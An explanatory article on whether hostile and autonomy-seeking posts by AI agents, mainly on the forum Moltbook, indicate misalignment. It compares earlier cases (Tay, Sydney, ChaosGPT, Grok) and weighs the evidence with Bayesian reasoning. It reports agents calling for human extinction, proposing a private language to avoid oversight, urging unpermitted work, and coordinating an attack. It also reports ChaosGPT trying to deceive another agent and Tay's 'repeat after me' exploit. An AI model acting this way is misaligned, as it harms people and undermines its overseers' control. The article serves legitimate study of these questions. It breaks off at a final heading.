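# Hostile and autonomy-seeking talk among AI agents as evidence of misalignment

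## AI agents, agent forums and the talk that caused alarm

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools and memory, so it can act as well as write text. An agent forum is a site or shared channel where agents read and answer one another's messages. In 2026 some messages on these forums caused public alarm. Some were hostile talk, which expressed contempt for humans, threatened them or called for action against them. Others were autonomy talk, in which agents claimed or demanded freedom from human direction or observation. An evaluator has to decide whether such talk is a warning about the models or a product of the instructions, characters and human authors behind the accounts. The main public case is Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026. In a very different case, OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on the AI company Hugging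 Face in July 2026.

### From language model to forum member

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It does nothing between requests, and it keeps nothing from one request to the next unless someone supplies the earlier text again. An agent framework is software that works around these limits. It assembles the model's input from standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, the latest message and a list of tools the model may use for tasks such as reading a file, running a command or fetching a web page. If the model responds with a request to use a tool, the framework runs the tool, appends the result to the input and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer.

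Most of Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, a free framework that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. He called it Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and settled on OpenClaw at the end of January. The agents on the site are still called "moltys". An owner installs OpenClaw on a computer, connects it to a model such as Anthropic's Claude, and gives it orders through an ordinary messaging app. Many owners also gave it access to their email and files.

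OpenClaw agents differ from one another mostly in their folders of plain text files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide from a research group that ran several of these agents, describes the files as a scaffold that supplies identity, memory and capabilities without any hard-coding. A file named SOUL.md describes the agent's character, and the agent reads it at the start of every session. OpenClaw advises owners to keep that file for "voice, stance, and style" and to put operating rules elsewhere.

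OpenClaw's default settings file, the *SOUL.md template*, opens with the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It includes instructions to have opinions, describes the files as the agent's memory, and ends with an invitation to update the file "as you learn who you are". It also says to behave as a guest in the owner's life and to check before taking public actions that nobody requested. January's agents may have started from different wording, and owners could replace all of it. Still, an agent that reflects publicly on who it is may be roughly following its settings file.

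In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described how such an agent joined the forum. The owner sent it a link to SKILL.md, a file on Moltbook's server. In OpenClaw, a skill is a bundle of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that adds an ability. Following the file's instructions, the agent downloaded the rest of the skill, registered an account and sent its owner a claim link. The owner then posted a tweet to prove ownership. After that, the agent read, posted and commented by sending commands to the site's programming interface. Human visitors could view the site's pages but had no button for posting.

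An agent could return to Moltbook the next day without being prompted by its owner because OpenClaw had a heartbeat, a timer that starts a turn automatically. According to OpenClaw's spring 2026 documentation, the timer fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some Anthropic log-ins. Each time, the model receives a standard prompt to read a checklist file, HEARTBEAT.md, and follow it strictly. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed acknowledgement, which the software discards. Moltbook's skill had the agent add an item to the checklist: if at least four hours have passed since the last visit, fetch another instruction file from moltbook.com and follow it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes a later design in which ordinary scheduled jobs do this work.

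So an agent could post while its owner was asleep, but it still depended on the owner having installed the skill and on instructions that the site's operator could change at any time. Willison disliked the dependence on the operator's instructions on security grounds, since a compromised moltbook.com could have sent new orders to every agent that checked in. These dependencies also matter for interpretation, because an agent can post a particular message without being told to even when people directed nearly everything that led up to it. Owners could also tell their agents what to post, or write the posts themselves, so it may be unclear who wrote a given post.

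### Moltbook from launch to sale

Matt Schlicht, chief executive of Octane AI, launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. The site copies Reddit's format, with votes, threaded comments and topic groups called submolts. Schlicht directed an AI assistant to build it and said he had not written a single line of its code. Some press reports credit the site to the wrong person. Mint calls Steinberger the head of Octane AI and the site's developer, and attributes Schlicht's remark to him.

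The site grew very fast, at least by its own counter. The front page that Willison captured on 30 January showed 32,912 agents, 3,130 posts and 22,046 comments. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026), an analysis from Tsinghua University, reports over 150,000 registrations within 72 hours of the launch and nearly 43,000 posts a day by 31 January. By 5 February the site claimed more than 1.6 million agents.

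The registration figure is a poor measure of how many agents took part. Researchers at the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the site's database, and one of them, Gal Nagli, told Fortune (2026) that he had directed his own agent to register a million users. Li's collection of 91,792 posts and 405,707 comments comes from 22,020 agents. That is still a large forum, but much smaller than the headlines suggested.

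Wiz could count the owners because the database was open. The site sent a database key to every visitor's browser, which is normal practice, but its builders had left out the access rules that make such a key harmless. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the key exposed about 35,000 email addresses, the agents' private messages, and 1.5 million authentication tokens, each of which let a stranger post as the agent it belonged to. Wiz also managed to edit existing posts. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly had independently found the same flaw, and 404 Media reported that anyone could take control of the site's agents. Wiz first wrote to the site's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last of four fixes was made at 01:00 UTC on 1 February.

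Moltbook then went offline for about 44 hours. Li dates the start of the shutdown to 31 January in one passage and 1 February in another; the later date fits a 44-hour shutdown that ended on 3 February. During the shutdown, the operators reset every agent's token, so no agent could return until its owner noticed the outage and reconnected it.

On 10 March Meta said it had bought the forum. According to Reuters' *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (2026), the deal brought Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr into Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research unit. Business Today's *Meta acquires viral AI social networking platform Moltbook* (2026) gave their starting date as 16 March and said Meta had not disclosed the price. The forum stayed open, and in early June its counter showed about 2.9 million registered agents, with about 207,000 listed as human-verified.

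### The posts

Much of what the agents wrote in the first days was not alarming. In *Best Of Moltbook*, a collection of posts from those days on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the most upvoted post was about a routine coding job. In the second most upvoted, written in Chinese, an agent complained about context compression, in which the software condenses an agent's earlier text to fit the model's limits. The agent had forgotten its first Moltbook account and registered another. The agents also wrote a good deal about consciousness, and they had a mock religion called Crustafarianism.

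The most widely shared post, titled "THE AI MANIFESTO: TOTAL PURGE", came from an account named "evil". It called humans a failure, made of "rot and greed", and said of AI systems, "We are not tools. We are the new gods." According to nextpit, it set out a four-step plan for "total human extinction", with humanity's greed, weakness and destruction of the environment among its reasons. The technology investor Bryan Johnson shared a screenshot and, as Futurism reported, called it "terrifying". The account seemed to have gone from the site by the time Hindustan Times published *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans*.

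The account's name is a reason for caution in interpreting its posts. It is unclear who chose the name "evil", but a model writing under it already has a role to play. Nextpit's reporter asked what else one should expect from such a bot.

Other agents replied to the manifesto. According to nextpit, some agreed with it, but most were dismissive or made little sense. One agent, u/profwhiskers, mocked the post for "giving edgy teenager energy". These replies came from the same forum, through the same software, and probably in many cases from the same few models. The manifesto and the mockery should therefore be treated the same way as evidence about the models, since a character file or a human author could explain either one.

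Other posts worried people because of what they might lead to. Agents discussed an "agent-only language" that would let them talk, in the words Futurism quoted, "without human oversight", and one urged the others to "join the revolution!" by building their own website without human help. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, mentioned the discussions of "how to speak privately" when he praised the site as the most remarkable thing of its kind he had recently seen. This is autonomy talk in the strict sense, since its aim is freedom from observation. The agents already had direct messages, which looked private, but Wiz found 4,060 of these conversations stored unencrypted in the site's database. In some of them, agents had shared working credentials for OpenAI's services.

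In a post titled "The humans are screenshotting us", an agent with the account name eudaemon_0 wrote that people on Twitter were sharing the agents' conversations with captions such as "they're conspiring", and that one of its own posts had been shared as proof of a conspiracy. It added that it had a Twitter account and had been replying to these people. Mint presented the post in an article about agents "plotting to overthrow their human owners". In the passages Mint quoted, the agent complains about being misread, but it describes no plot and does not demand to be left unobserved. The passages also include the unsettling detail that the agent was following what people said about it online.

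Other posts were jokes, such as one that offered the agent's human for sale with "special offers", or complaints, such as the description of Moltbook as a "digital cage" that The Express Tribune's *Moltbook* highlighted. "The Nightly Build" caused less fear but may deserve more attention. In it, an agent advised others to stop waiting for prompts and to build things while their owners slept: "If it's bad, they'll revert it. If it's good, you just leveled up." Another agent replied that its human had just approved such a routine. The advice sounds like a career coach's and is meant to please the owner, but it recommends acting without permission. An ordinary OpenClaw agent could have followed it that same night, though it probably could not have brought about total human extinction.

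### Words and dispositions

Anyone who treats one of these posts as a warning is claiming that its words are linked to what the model would do elsewhere. Researchers have separate terms for the character a model displays and for its underlying tendencies.

A persona is the character a model presents, and it depends on the model's training, its instructions and the conversation so far. Astral Codex Ten describes an agent whose Indonesian owner, Ainun Najib, used it to remind his family to pray five times a day. On Moltbook, the agent offered an Islamic perspective in reply to a post about moving from one underlying model to another. It also told an agent that claimed to have a sister that Islamic jurisprudence would probably recognise the kinship. The agent's daily task had given it this persona, so we need not suppose that the model has a religion. A different task would presumably have produced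 a different persona.

A disposition is a model's stable tendency to act in a certain way across prompts and settings. Anthropic has reported that two copies of Claude, left to converse about whatever they like, drift into talk of cosmic bliss. When the company had one AI system supervise another that ran a vending machine, staff sometimes found that the pair had spent the night talking about "eternal transcendence". No one had asked for this in either setting, so agent talk doesn't always reflect what somebody typed into a prompt. The recurrence across settings makes it look like a disposition.

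Misalignment is a disposition to pursue goals that the developer and user did not intend and would reject. Suppose programmers ask an agent to fix faulty software, and it regularly rewrites the tests so that the faults no longer show. The agent is pursuing passing tests instead of the working software they wanted. Scheming is pursuing unintended goals while hiding this from overseers. The agent would be scheming if it tampered with the tests only when it expected no review, and then reported that it had fixed the code.

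By these definitions, the manifesto is a poor example of scheming, since its author published it on a site whose front page welcomes humans to observe. The proposals for a private language come closer, although they too are public. Neither observation settles whether the models are misaligned, because a model with a bad disposition may never mention it, and hostile talk can come from a model that is only reciting a villain's speech.

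Tech Brew (2026) argued that any version of Moltbook would probably have included a "scary destroy-all-humans manifesto", because people are fond of stories about robots taking over and models learn from what people write. If so, the manifesto was likely to appear whether or not the models behind the accounts were dangerous. But the accounts belonged to agents, which can act as well as write. On the same forum that week, one agent described how its owner had given it remote control of his phone, and how it had opened the maps and scrolled through his videos. Can an observer infer anything from hostile or autonomy-seeking talk about how these models would act?

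## What could explain hostile talk, and how much the talk can show

We can infer something from hostile talk, but how much depends on what else could have produced it. A human may have written a hostile post or told the agent to write it. The model may have been playing a character suggested by its prompt or training text. Its conversation with other agents may have led it to write something hostile. Or the model may have a misaligned disposition. Several of these explanations can apply to the same post, and on Moltbook they probably often did.

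Eudaemon_0, the agent that objected to the screenshots, is a good example of the mixture. It campaigned for encrypted messaging between agents, safe from "humans watching the feed", which understandably worried people. But the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* that the agent's human user had built the messaging app it preferred. He attributed the campaign to excessive loyalty to the owner, perhaps with some direct control by the owner. The agent was also fixated on *ikhlas*, an Islamic idea of sincerity it had picked up from the agent that reminded a family to pray. Alexander guessed that the app kept other agents' messages permanently in eudaemon_0's prompt. If he is right, an owner's project and another agent's influence both shaped its posts, and neither requires a misaligned model.

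An owner's order can also be so vague that the model has to decide for itself what to say. Alexander searched for people who had published their Moltbook prompts and found only four examples, most of them some version of "be crazy" or "go viral". A model told to go viral may well pursue its owner's goal by imitating villains from its training text.

### What each explanation predicts

The explanations differ in what an evaluator should expect to see before and after the post.

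| Explanation | Timing | Context | Repetition | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human wrote or ordered it | Follows the owner's waking hours, a product launch or a news story | Fits the owner's interests, whatever the thread is about | Stops when the owner loses interest | Nothing follows in the agent's other work unless the owner orders that too |
| The model played a character | Can begin on the agent's first scheduled visit | Comes and goes with the character file, account name or setting | Returns with the same prompt and disappears under a neutral one | Acts may fit the character while the prompt stays in place |
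| The group conversation drove it | Builds up after other agents' hostile messages | Needs the thread; the agent does not write this way alone | Echoes other agents' phrases and fades when the history is gone | The agent may join a group action but does its owner's tasks normally |
| The model is misaligned | Need not follow the owner or the thread; may follow opportunities to act | Survives changes of prompt, character and company | The same aim recurs in separate agents that run on the same model | Acts serve the aim, even in work where nobody mentioned it |

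An assigned character and a misaligned disposition are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because either can produce hostile words and then hostile acts. An evaluator can remove the character and check whether the hostility remains, which is the idea behind the experiments on assigned characters. A misaligned disposition should persist without the account name and the character file. But training can also make a character stable, and a stable hostile character is a misaligned disposition by any useful definition.

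### How far a post should move an estimate

Probability theory has a short rule for revising an estimate after an observation:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The prior odds are the odds before an observation, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

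Suppose, using invented numbers, that an evaluator gives a 5% chance that a model is misaligned, and then an agent running on it posts a rant against humanity. A misaligned model would produce such a rant 90% of the time in this setting, and a sound model 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 90/80, or 1.125. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/19 by 1.125 gives odds of about 0.059, which is a probability of 5.6%. The probability barely rises because a sound model is almost as likely as a misaligned one to produce the rant.

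Suppose instead that the agent sabotages its owner's work. A misaligned model would do this 30% of the time and a sound one 1% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 30. The odds of misalignment rise to about 1.58, and the probability to about 61%. A misaligned model is much less likely to sabotage work than to rant (30% against 90%), but sabotage is stronger evidence of misalignment because a sound model hardly ever does it.

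The 80% is high because it includes every innocent cause of hostile talk, such as an owner who wants attention, a character file that describes a villain, or a thread that has already turned hostile. Ruling these out makes the talk more informative. If the agent had a neutral prompt, no human editor and no hostile posts around it, a rant might be 20% likely from a misaligned model and only 2% likely from a sound one. Both figures are lower than before, but their ratio is now 10, which raises the estimate from 5% to about 34%. This is why it is worth finding out who wrote a post before arguing about what it means.

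The number of hostile posts is a poor measure of the evidence for misalignment. Ten rants with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 each would together raise the estimated probability of misalignment to about 15%, but only if they were independent of one another once we know whether the model is misaligned. Ten rants from one character file, or from ten agents that copied one another, are closer to a single observation.

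The rule also explains why people left Moltbook with the views they had brought to it. Someone who began at 50% would be at 53% after the first rant in the example. That person and the evaluator who began at 5% would then be slightly further apart than before, and a few more similar screenshots wouldn't close the gap. To use the rule, an evaluator has to judge the prior and get the likelihoods from tests of how often sound and misaligned models talk this way.

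### Would a schemer post a manifesto?

Open hostility is arguably evidence against at least one kind of misalignment, scheming, because scheming depends on concealment. Humans read Moltbook, and a call for human extinction could lead them to investigate the model, retrain it or switch it off. A schemer competent enough to foresee this would keep quiet. On this argument, a public manifesto is less likely from a competent schemer than from an aligned model playing a villain, so the likelihood ratio for scheming is below 1.

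This argument is correct but limited. A skilled schemer would behave as an aligned model does, which includes writing a villain's speech when the prompt calls for one, because an agent that refused to play any villain would stand out. For such a schemer the likelihood ratio is about 1, so the manifesto is no evidence either way. The argument is also weaker on a channel that agents take to be private, where a schemer has much less reason to keep quiet, so it shouldn't be applied unchanged to the unsanctioned board that OpenAI's agents used in July.

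The bigger problem with assuming that a dangerous model would never voice hostility is that a misaligned model may be neither competent nor consistent. Some broadly misaligned models have been quite open about it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) discusses a result called emergent misalignment, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests. The model then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, so an observer relying on that assumption would have wrongly judged it safe.

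Hostile talk could also come from an incoherent model. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) asks whether failing AI systems will systematically pursue goals that nobody intended or take nonsensical actions that further no goal. An incoherent model might rant in public and later do harm, with no plan connecting the two. Anthropic has also tested whether its pre-release audits can catch models that it trained to sabotage the company overtly, so it evidently does not assume that a dangerous model will be discreet.

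The two sides are compatible, because a message can make scheming less likely and still be a reason to look harder at the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 5% prior for misalignment is made up of 2% for a careful schemer and 3% for a careless model, which is misaligned but conceals nothing. Suppose also that the schemer has a 5% chance of producing a certain message, the careless model 60%, and a sound model 20%. After the message, the estimate for the schemer falls from 2% to about 0.5%, while the estimate for the careless model rises from 3% to about 8.6%. The total estimate for misalignment therefore rises from 5% to about 9%.

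### The model and its characters

The idea that a language model plays characters owes much to Janus's *Simulators*, a forum post from September 2022. A model like GPT learns to continue text, and it can continue a hero's lines or a murderer's equally well. Janus called the model a simulator and the things that appear in its text simulacra. Janus compared the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern rocks and agents with opposite values but have no goals of their own. On this account, a character's speech gives little reason to attribute the character's goals to GPT.

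Janus described GPT as a simulator "insofar as it is inner-aligned", a condition that people tend to drop when they repeat the idea. It means roughly that training has produced a network that aims at prediction and has not acquired some other goal. The simulator account therefore explains how a model with no other goal could write a manifesto. Since it assumes the model has no other goal, it can't be used to prove this, which is what the evaluator wants to know.

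*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a language model comes to play a character. The prompt describes a part, and the model continues with what someone fitting that description would probably say. Each exchange then becomes part of the text the model continues, so the conversation can extend or overwrite the original description. The training data contain many stories in which an AI turns on humans to protect itself, and a suitable prompt, perhaps even an account name like "evil", will lead the model to play that character.

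"Role-Play with Large Language Models" uses a game of twenty questions to show that a model need not have settled on anything behind its words. The model is asked to think of an object, answer questions about it, and then reveal it. When that last answer is regenerated several times, the model sometimes names a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start. The paper argues that a model likewise keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows the range as the text goes on. On this view, "it is role-play all the way down," and users who coax threats out of a chatbot have not uncovered its true voice, because it doesn't have one.

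Shanahan and colleagues draw a practical test from this account and apply it to false statements. If a model is making things up, its answers will vary widely in meaning when the same question is run many times. Consistent answers suggest that the model is either sincerely mistaken or playing a deceptive character, and changing the context helps to tell which. Their example is a model that a crook has prompted to sell overpriced cars. It must lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age, so an investigator who plays both buyers will catch it. An evaluator could test a hostile post similarly, by regenerating it and then changing the context. But their paper is about base models, which are trained only to predict text. The models on Moltbook had extensive further training, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear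 how well their account holds for such models.

*The Persona Selection Model* covers the later stage. On this view, a model learns many characters from the text it is first trained on, and further training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users normally meet. Marks and colleagues give an example directly relevant to alarming posts. They began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning for it with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". The opening words already implied a secret goal, and the model filled in the stock goal of the runaway AI in stories and thought experiments. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training would have encouraged that goal.

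The persona selection model gives a reason to take hostile talk seriously even if it comes from a character. If the Assistant's traits largely govern what the system does, a change in those traits will change its behaviour. On this account, training on insecure code leads to talk of harming humans because the model infers what sort of person would secretly put flaws in someone's program. Marks and colleagues also consider an Assistant that believes humans have mistreated it. The model might then portray it as resentful, and a resentful Assistant might sabotage its developer. An agent that complains about unpaid labour could be performing for the forum or showing an early sign of such resentment, depending on whether the hostile character is the model's usual one or a temporary role.

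Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and how much talk can reveal depends on the answer. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system with no aims of its own, and only the character pursues goals. Talk would then be a reasonable guide to conduct, at least while the character lasts. At the other extreme, something alien wears the character as a mask, and neither hostile nor friendly talk would reveal much about it. Outside the usual chat format, models mostly continue text as base models do, with no sign of coherent goals, which Marks and colleagues count as evidence against the stronger versions of the mask view. In one of the exceptions, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model liked and one it disliked, and let the model continue the message. Although it was supposed to be writing the user's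 words, it wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time.

They also raise the possibility that the model is simulating a whole story and not just a character, and that in this story a helpful assistant gradually goes bad without any character having to plan it. A forum full of AI agents discussing their freedom could well begin such a story, and the tests of group conversation bear on whether the agents continue it.

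### When a played character has real tools

Even if an agent is only role-playing, Shanahan and colleagues wrote, its actions have real consequences when it can send email or use a bank account, and a user who has lost money gets little comfort from learning that the agent was playing a part. Shanahan's later *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats an agent's professed wish to survive as "mere" role-play, on the grounds that the agent has no self worth preserving. But when an agent plays an assistant and actually makes the purchases and sends the emails, Shanahan finds "little to distinguish role play from authenticity". The same reasoning applies to an agent that plays a saboteur and actually deletes files.

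Hostile talk can do harm whether or not the agent means it. After an agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh to shame him into accepting its code, he said that when a man breaks into your house, it makes no difference whether he is a career criminal or is trying out the lifestyle. The blog post *72 hours of AI civilization* quotes this remark and adds that a simulated argument can still persuade, even though a simulated fire gives off no heat. This matters on a forum where each post becomes input for other agents, because some of them can run commands.

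Alexander proposed asking whether the talk has real causes and real effects, rather than whether it is sincere. If an agent says it hates working on a cryptocurrency site, an observer could check whether it is really working on one, and whether it picks a different project the next day when its owner offers a choice. If a mock religion forbids the use of tools on the Sabbath, an observer could check whether its members stop using them in their ordinary work. He imagined a man at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian warlord so faithfully that he raises a horde and takes over the city. Nobody would then care that he was playing. After a weekend on Moltbook, Alexander's verdict was "not too real yet", mainly because the agents were good at founding things but did not keep them going well.

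The objection is correct, but it is about harm and doesn't change the likelihood ratio. An aligned model with a villain's character file and access to a company's servers may be very dangerous without providing any evidence about the model's disposition. The evaluator needs to estimate separately whether the model is misaligned and what this agent might do with its current prompt and tools. Removing the file or the access may be enough to deal with the danger from this agent, but it would not be enough if the model were misaligned, because the same model runs in many other agents.

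Alexander suspected that "fake evil plotting would converge to real evil plotting" once the agents became competent enough to carry out a plot. Alignment training ought to prevent this by making the agents stop role-playing when the plot turned serious. But a lobster-themed forum might be so unlike the chats used in training that the training would not work there. In February he could not tell whether it would.

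## How earlier cases of hostile AI talk turned out

One way to choose a prior for a forum like Moltbook is to look at how earlier alarms about AI talk turned out. Six cases between 2016 and 2025 became famous, and people tried to explain most of them. There are three possible explanations for such a case. Observers may have misread the output of a system that was doing roughly what its makers or users had set it to do. The system may have had a real fault in its prompt or training, although it was not plotting anything. Or it may have had a stable aim that nobody gave it and that it kept pursuing when its prompt and the people or agents it talked with changed.

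Faults should not be grouped with misreadings as false alarms, because a fault needs repair, and the hostile talk may be how the developer finds out about it.

### A private language and an assigned villain

In 2017, researchers at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained chatbots to bargain with one another over books, hats and balls. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens those that help it reach its goal. Nothing in the goal rewarded proper English, so the bots drifted into a shorthand. For example, "i i can i i i everything else" meant the speaker would take three items and the other bot could have the rest. The Telegraph reported that Facebook had shut down robots that had invented their own language, and many reports suggested the company acted out of fear. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017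 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the researchers adjusted the set-up because they wanted bots that could bargain with people, and then carried on.

These bots only exchanged offers and wrote nothing hostile. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, told Kahn that the reaction to Moltbook felt like "that same movie" again, with people attributing intentions to output that had a mechanical explanation. He also suspected that coverage of his experiment had ended up in the training data of Moltbook's models. If so, the agents that proposed a private language in 2026 may partly have been repeating that coverage.

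Batra's judgement has held, but the shorthand was real and came from a gap in the training goal, so the case was also a minor training fault. Kahn argues that Moltbook was different because its models were no longer learning from what they did there, so secrecy could earn them no reward. But he thinks that agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning, and made to cooperate, might well develop messages that humans struggle to follow. Other researchers have seen agents invent their own signals in cooperative games. Readers in 2017 were wrong to fear a plot, but they could reasonably have worried about training that gives agents no reason to keep their messages readable.

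ChaosGPT, from April 2023, is the closest precedent for the Moltbook manifesto. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reported that a user had told Auto-GPT, an early agent framework, to act as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its goals included destroying humanity, dominating the world and becoming immortal. It could browse the web, save files, run code and talk to other agents, and the user set it to run continuously.

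The agent searched for the most destructive weapon ever built, found the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, and decided to look for followers on Twitter. There it called humans "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and said it was committed to eliminating them. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023), its only effect on the world by then was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. Some people in the Auto-GPT community were horrified, while Vice found it funny. The cause of the hostile talk was never in doubt, because the user had published the agent's goals.

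It was a mistake to read ChaosGPT's tweets as the model's own wishes. ChaosGPT, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, brought in a second GPT-3.5 agent to research weapons, and that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then planned to deceive the other agent and tell it to ignore its programming. This failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself. Two agents on what seems to have been the same model thus took opposite positions on destroying humanity, and the obvious difference between them was the assigned character. This was a single run, not a designed experiment, but it is what we should expect if the hostility came from the prompt.

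That interpretation has held up, though people were calm about the danger in large part because the agent was incompetent. GPT-3.5 was arguably also at fault for accepting such a goal.

### Three systems with real faults

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was tweeting that feminists "should all die and burn in hell" and that Hitler was right. Tay could hurt people with its tweets but had no other way to act. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users on a vulnerability in the bot. The company had stress-tested Tay before release but admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack". According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016), the users found that Tay would repeat whatever they sent after the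 words "repeat after me".

Repetition probably doesn't explain everything Tay said. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* says the account began by parroting users and ended up generating racially and politically charged conversations of its own. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* recounts that some commentators compared Tay with XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot in China that had a reputation for kindness and, according to Microsoft, about 40 million users. The comparison suggests that the people Tay talked to mattered a great deal, but it is a loose comparison because the bots were separate products in different countries. Microsoft's explanation that a fault in Tay let strangers choose its words has broadly held up, and none of these accounts attributes a lasting aim to Tay.

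Bing's chatbot, often called by its code name, Sydney, is harder to classify. Microsoft opened it to a limited group of testers in February 2023, and within days some were publishing strange conversations. htxt described one as an existential crisis and another as the chatbot realising that it had no persistent memory. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose wrote that his own conversation so unsettled him that he couldn't sleep afterwards, GeekWire reported. Sydney could search the web and write replies, but it evidently could not send email or book flights, since users were asking Microsoft to add those features.

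Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, said the trouble arose in sessions of 15 or more questions and gave two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and cleared the conversation after each session. It later raised the session limit to six and let users choose between precise and creative tones.

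The limit was a sensible fix, but it was a poor test of the explanation because it ended conversations before the problem was likely to appear. It also left open why a search assistant would turn into this particular character. Several people encountered disturbing behaviour in separate conversations, which suggests that the model's training contributed to it. If so, Sydney may have had a disposition in the loose sense that it tended to behave in similar ways across conversations. However, these accounts do not show it pursuing one goal from one user to the next.

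Microsoft attributed Bing Chat's behaviour to long chats and described it mildly as "a style we didn't intend". Willison (2024), in *Notes from Bing Chat*, looked back on it as our first encounter with manipulative AI and said the chatbot had been "gaslighting and defaming people". His description is more accurate, because even if long chats set it off, the behaviour was more than a matter of style for the people the chatbot defamed.

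### Grok and the disputed prompt

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is the most recent and best-documented of the six cases. It replies to posts on X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler", a name from the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D. In some cases users had not asked for such content. Grok could search for material and publish replies under its own name, so here too the harm came from what it posted.

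xAI's explanation changed within days. On 9 July, in a statement that CBS News quoted, the company promised to block hate speech before Grok posted it and to update the model "where training could be improved". Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Late on 11 July, the company blamed old instructions that a software update had accidentally restored on the night of 7 July. The update was live for 16 hours.

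To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see whether the behaviour changed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines xAI identified. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and "reflect that in your response". A third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce any hate speech already in a thread.

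The experts who doubted the prompt explanation were mostly responding to an earlier version of it. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had added a line to Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Solomon Messing of New York University told Engadget, in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that a change in training was a more likely cause than this line. He said that if a system prompt was all that had kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, that was like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *No Grok No*, was confident that the same line would not have had this effect on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. He suspected fine-tuning and raised the possibility of emergent misalignment, as in the model trained to write insecure code.

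But Mowshowitz also passed on reports that the private version of Grok behaved normally while the public account was praising Hitler. If both versions ran on the same model, that difference is hard to explain by training alone. The timing also supports xAI's account, since the outburst followed the update within hours. Most likely, the instructions triggered the outburst, and Grok's training had made it unusually easy to trigger. On this explanation, both the prompt and the training were at fault, but Grok had no stable aim.

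Mowshowitz acknowledged that the worst examples were cherry-picked and partly engineered. Users could try to provoke Grok as many times as they liked, and they could hide instructions in their messages that would not show in a screenshot. He did not think this excused what happened.

A week later, the newer model, Grok 4, gave "MechaHitler" as its surname. It had no surname, so when someone asked for one, it searched the internet and found the joke about its predecessor. Willison (2025) quoted xAI's fix, which told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Treating this as a second, independent sign of Nazi sympathies would have counted the first outburst twice.

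The July outburst was not an isolated incident, although xAI called it one, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*. In May, Grok had kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa and had engaged in Holocaust denial, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change to its prompt and promised new checks. The *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, which the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2025) published, asked what those checks were and whether tests before the July release had shown any warning signs. Even if xAI was right about the cause in July, it had a recurring problem with how it changed and tested Grok's instructions.

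Tay, Sydney and Grok all had real faults, and their hostile talk was a useful sign of them, although there was no plot. All three failed in a similar way, by echoing what users had put in. Tay did this on command, Sydney did it without being designed to, and Grok had instructions to do it. An agent forum exposes the same weakness, and a stranger's post there might influence what an agent does as well as what it writes.

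### The revolution that the bots called off

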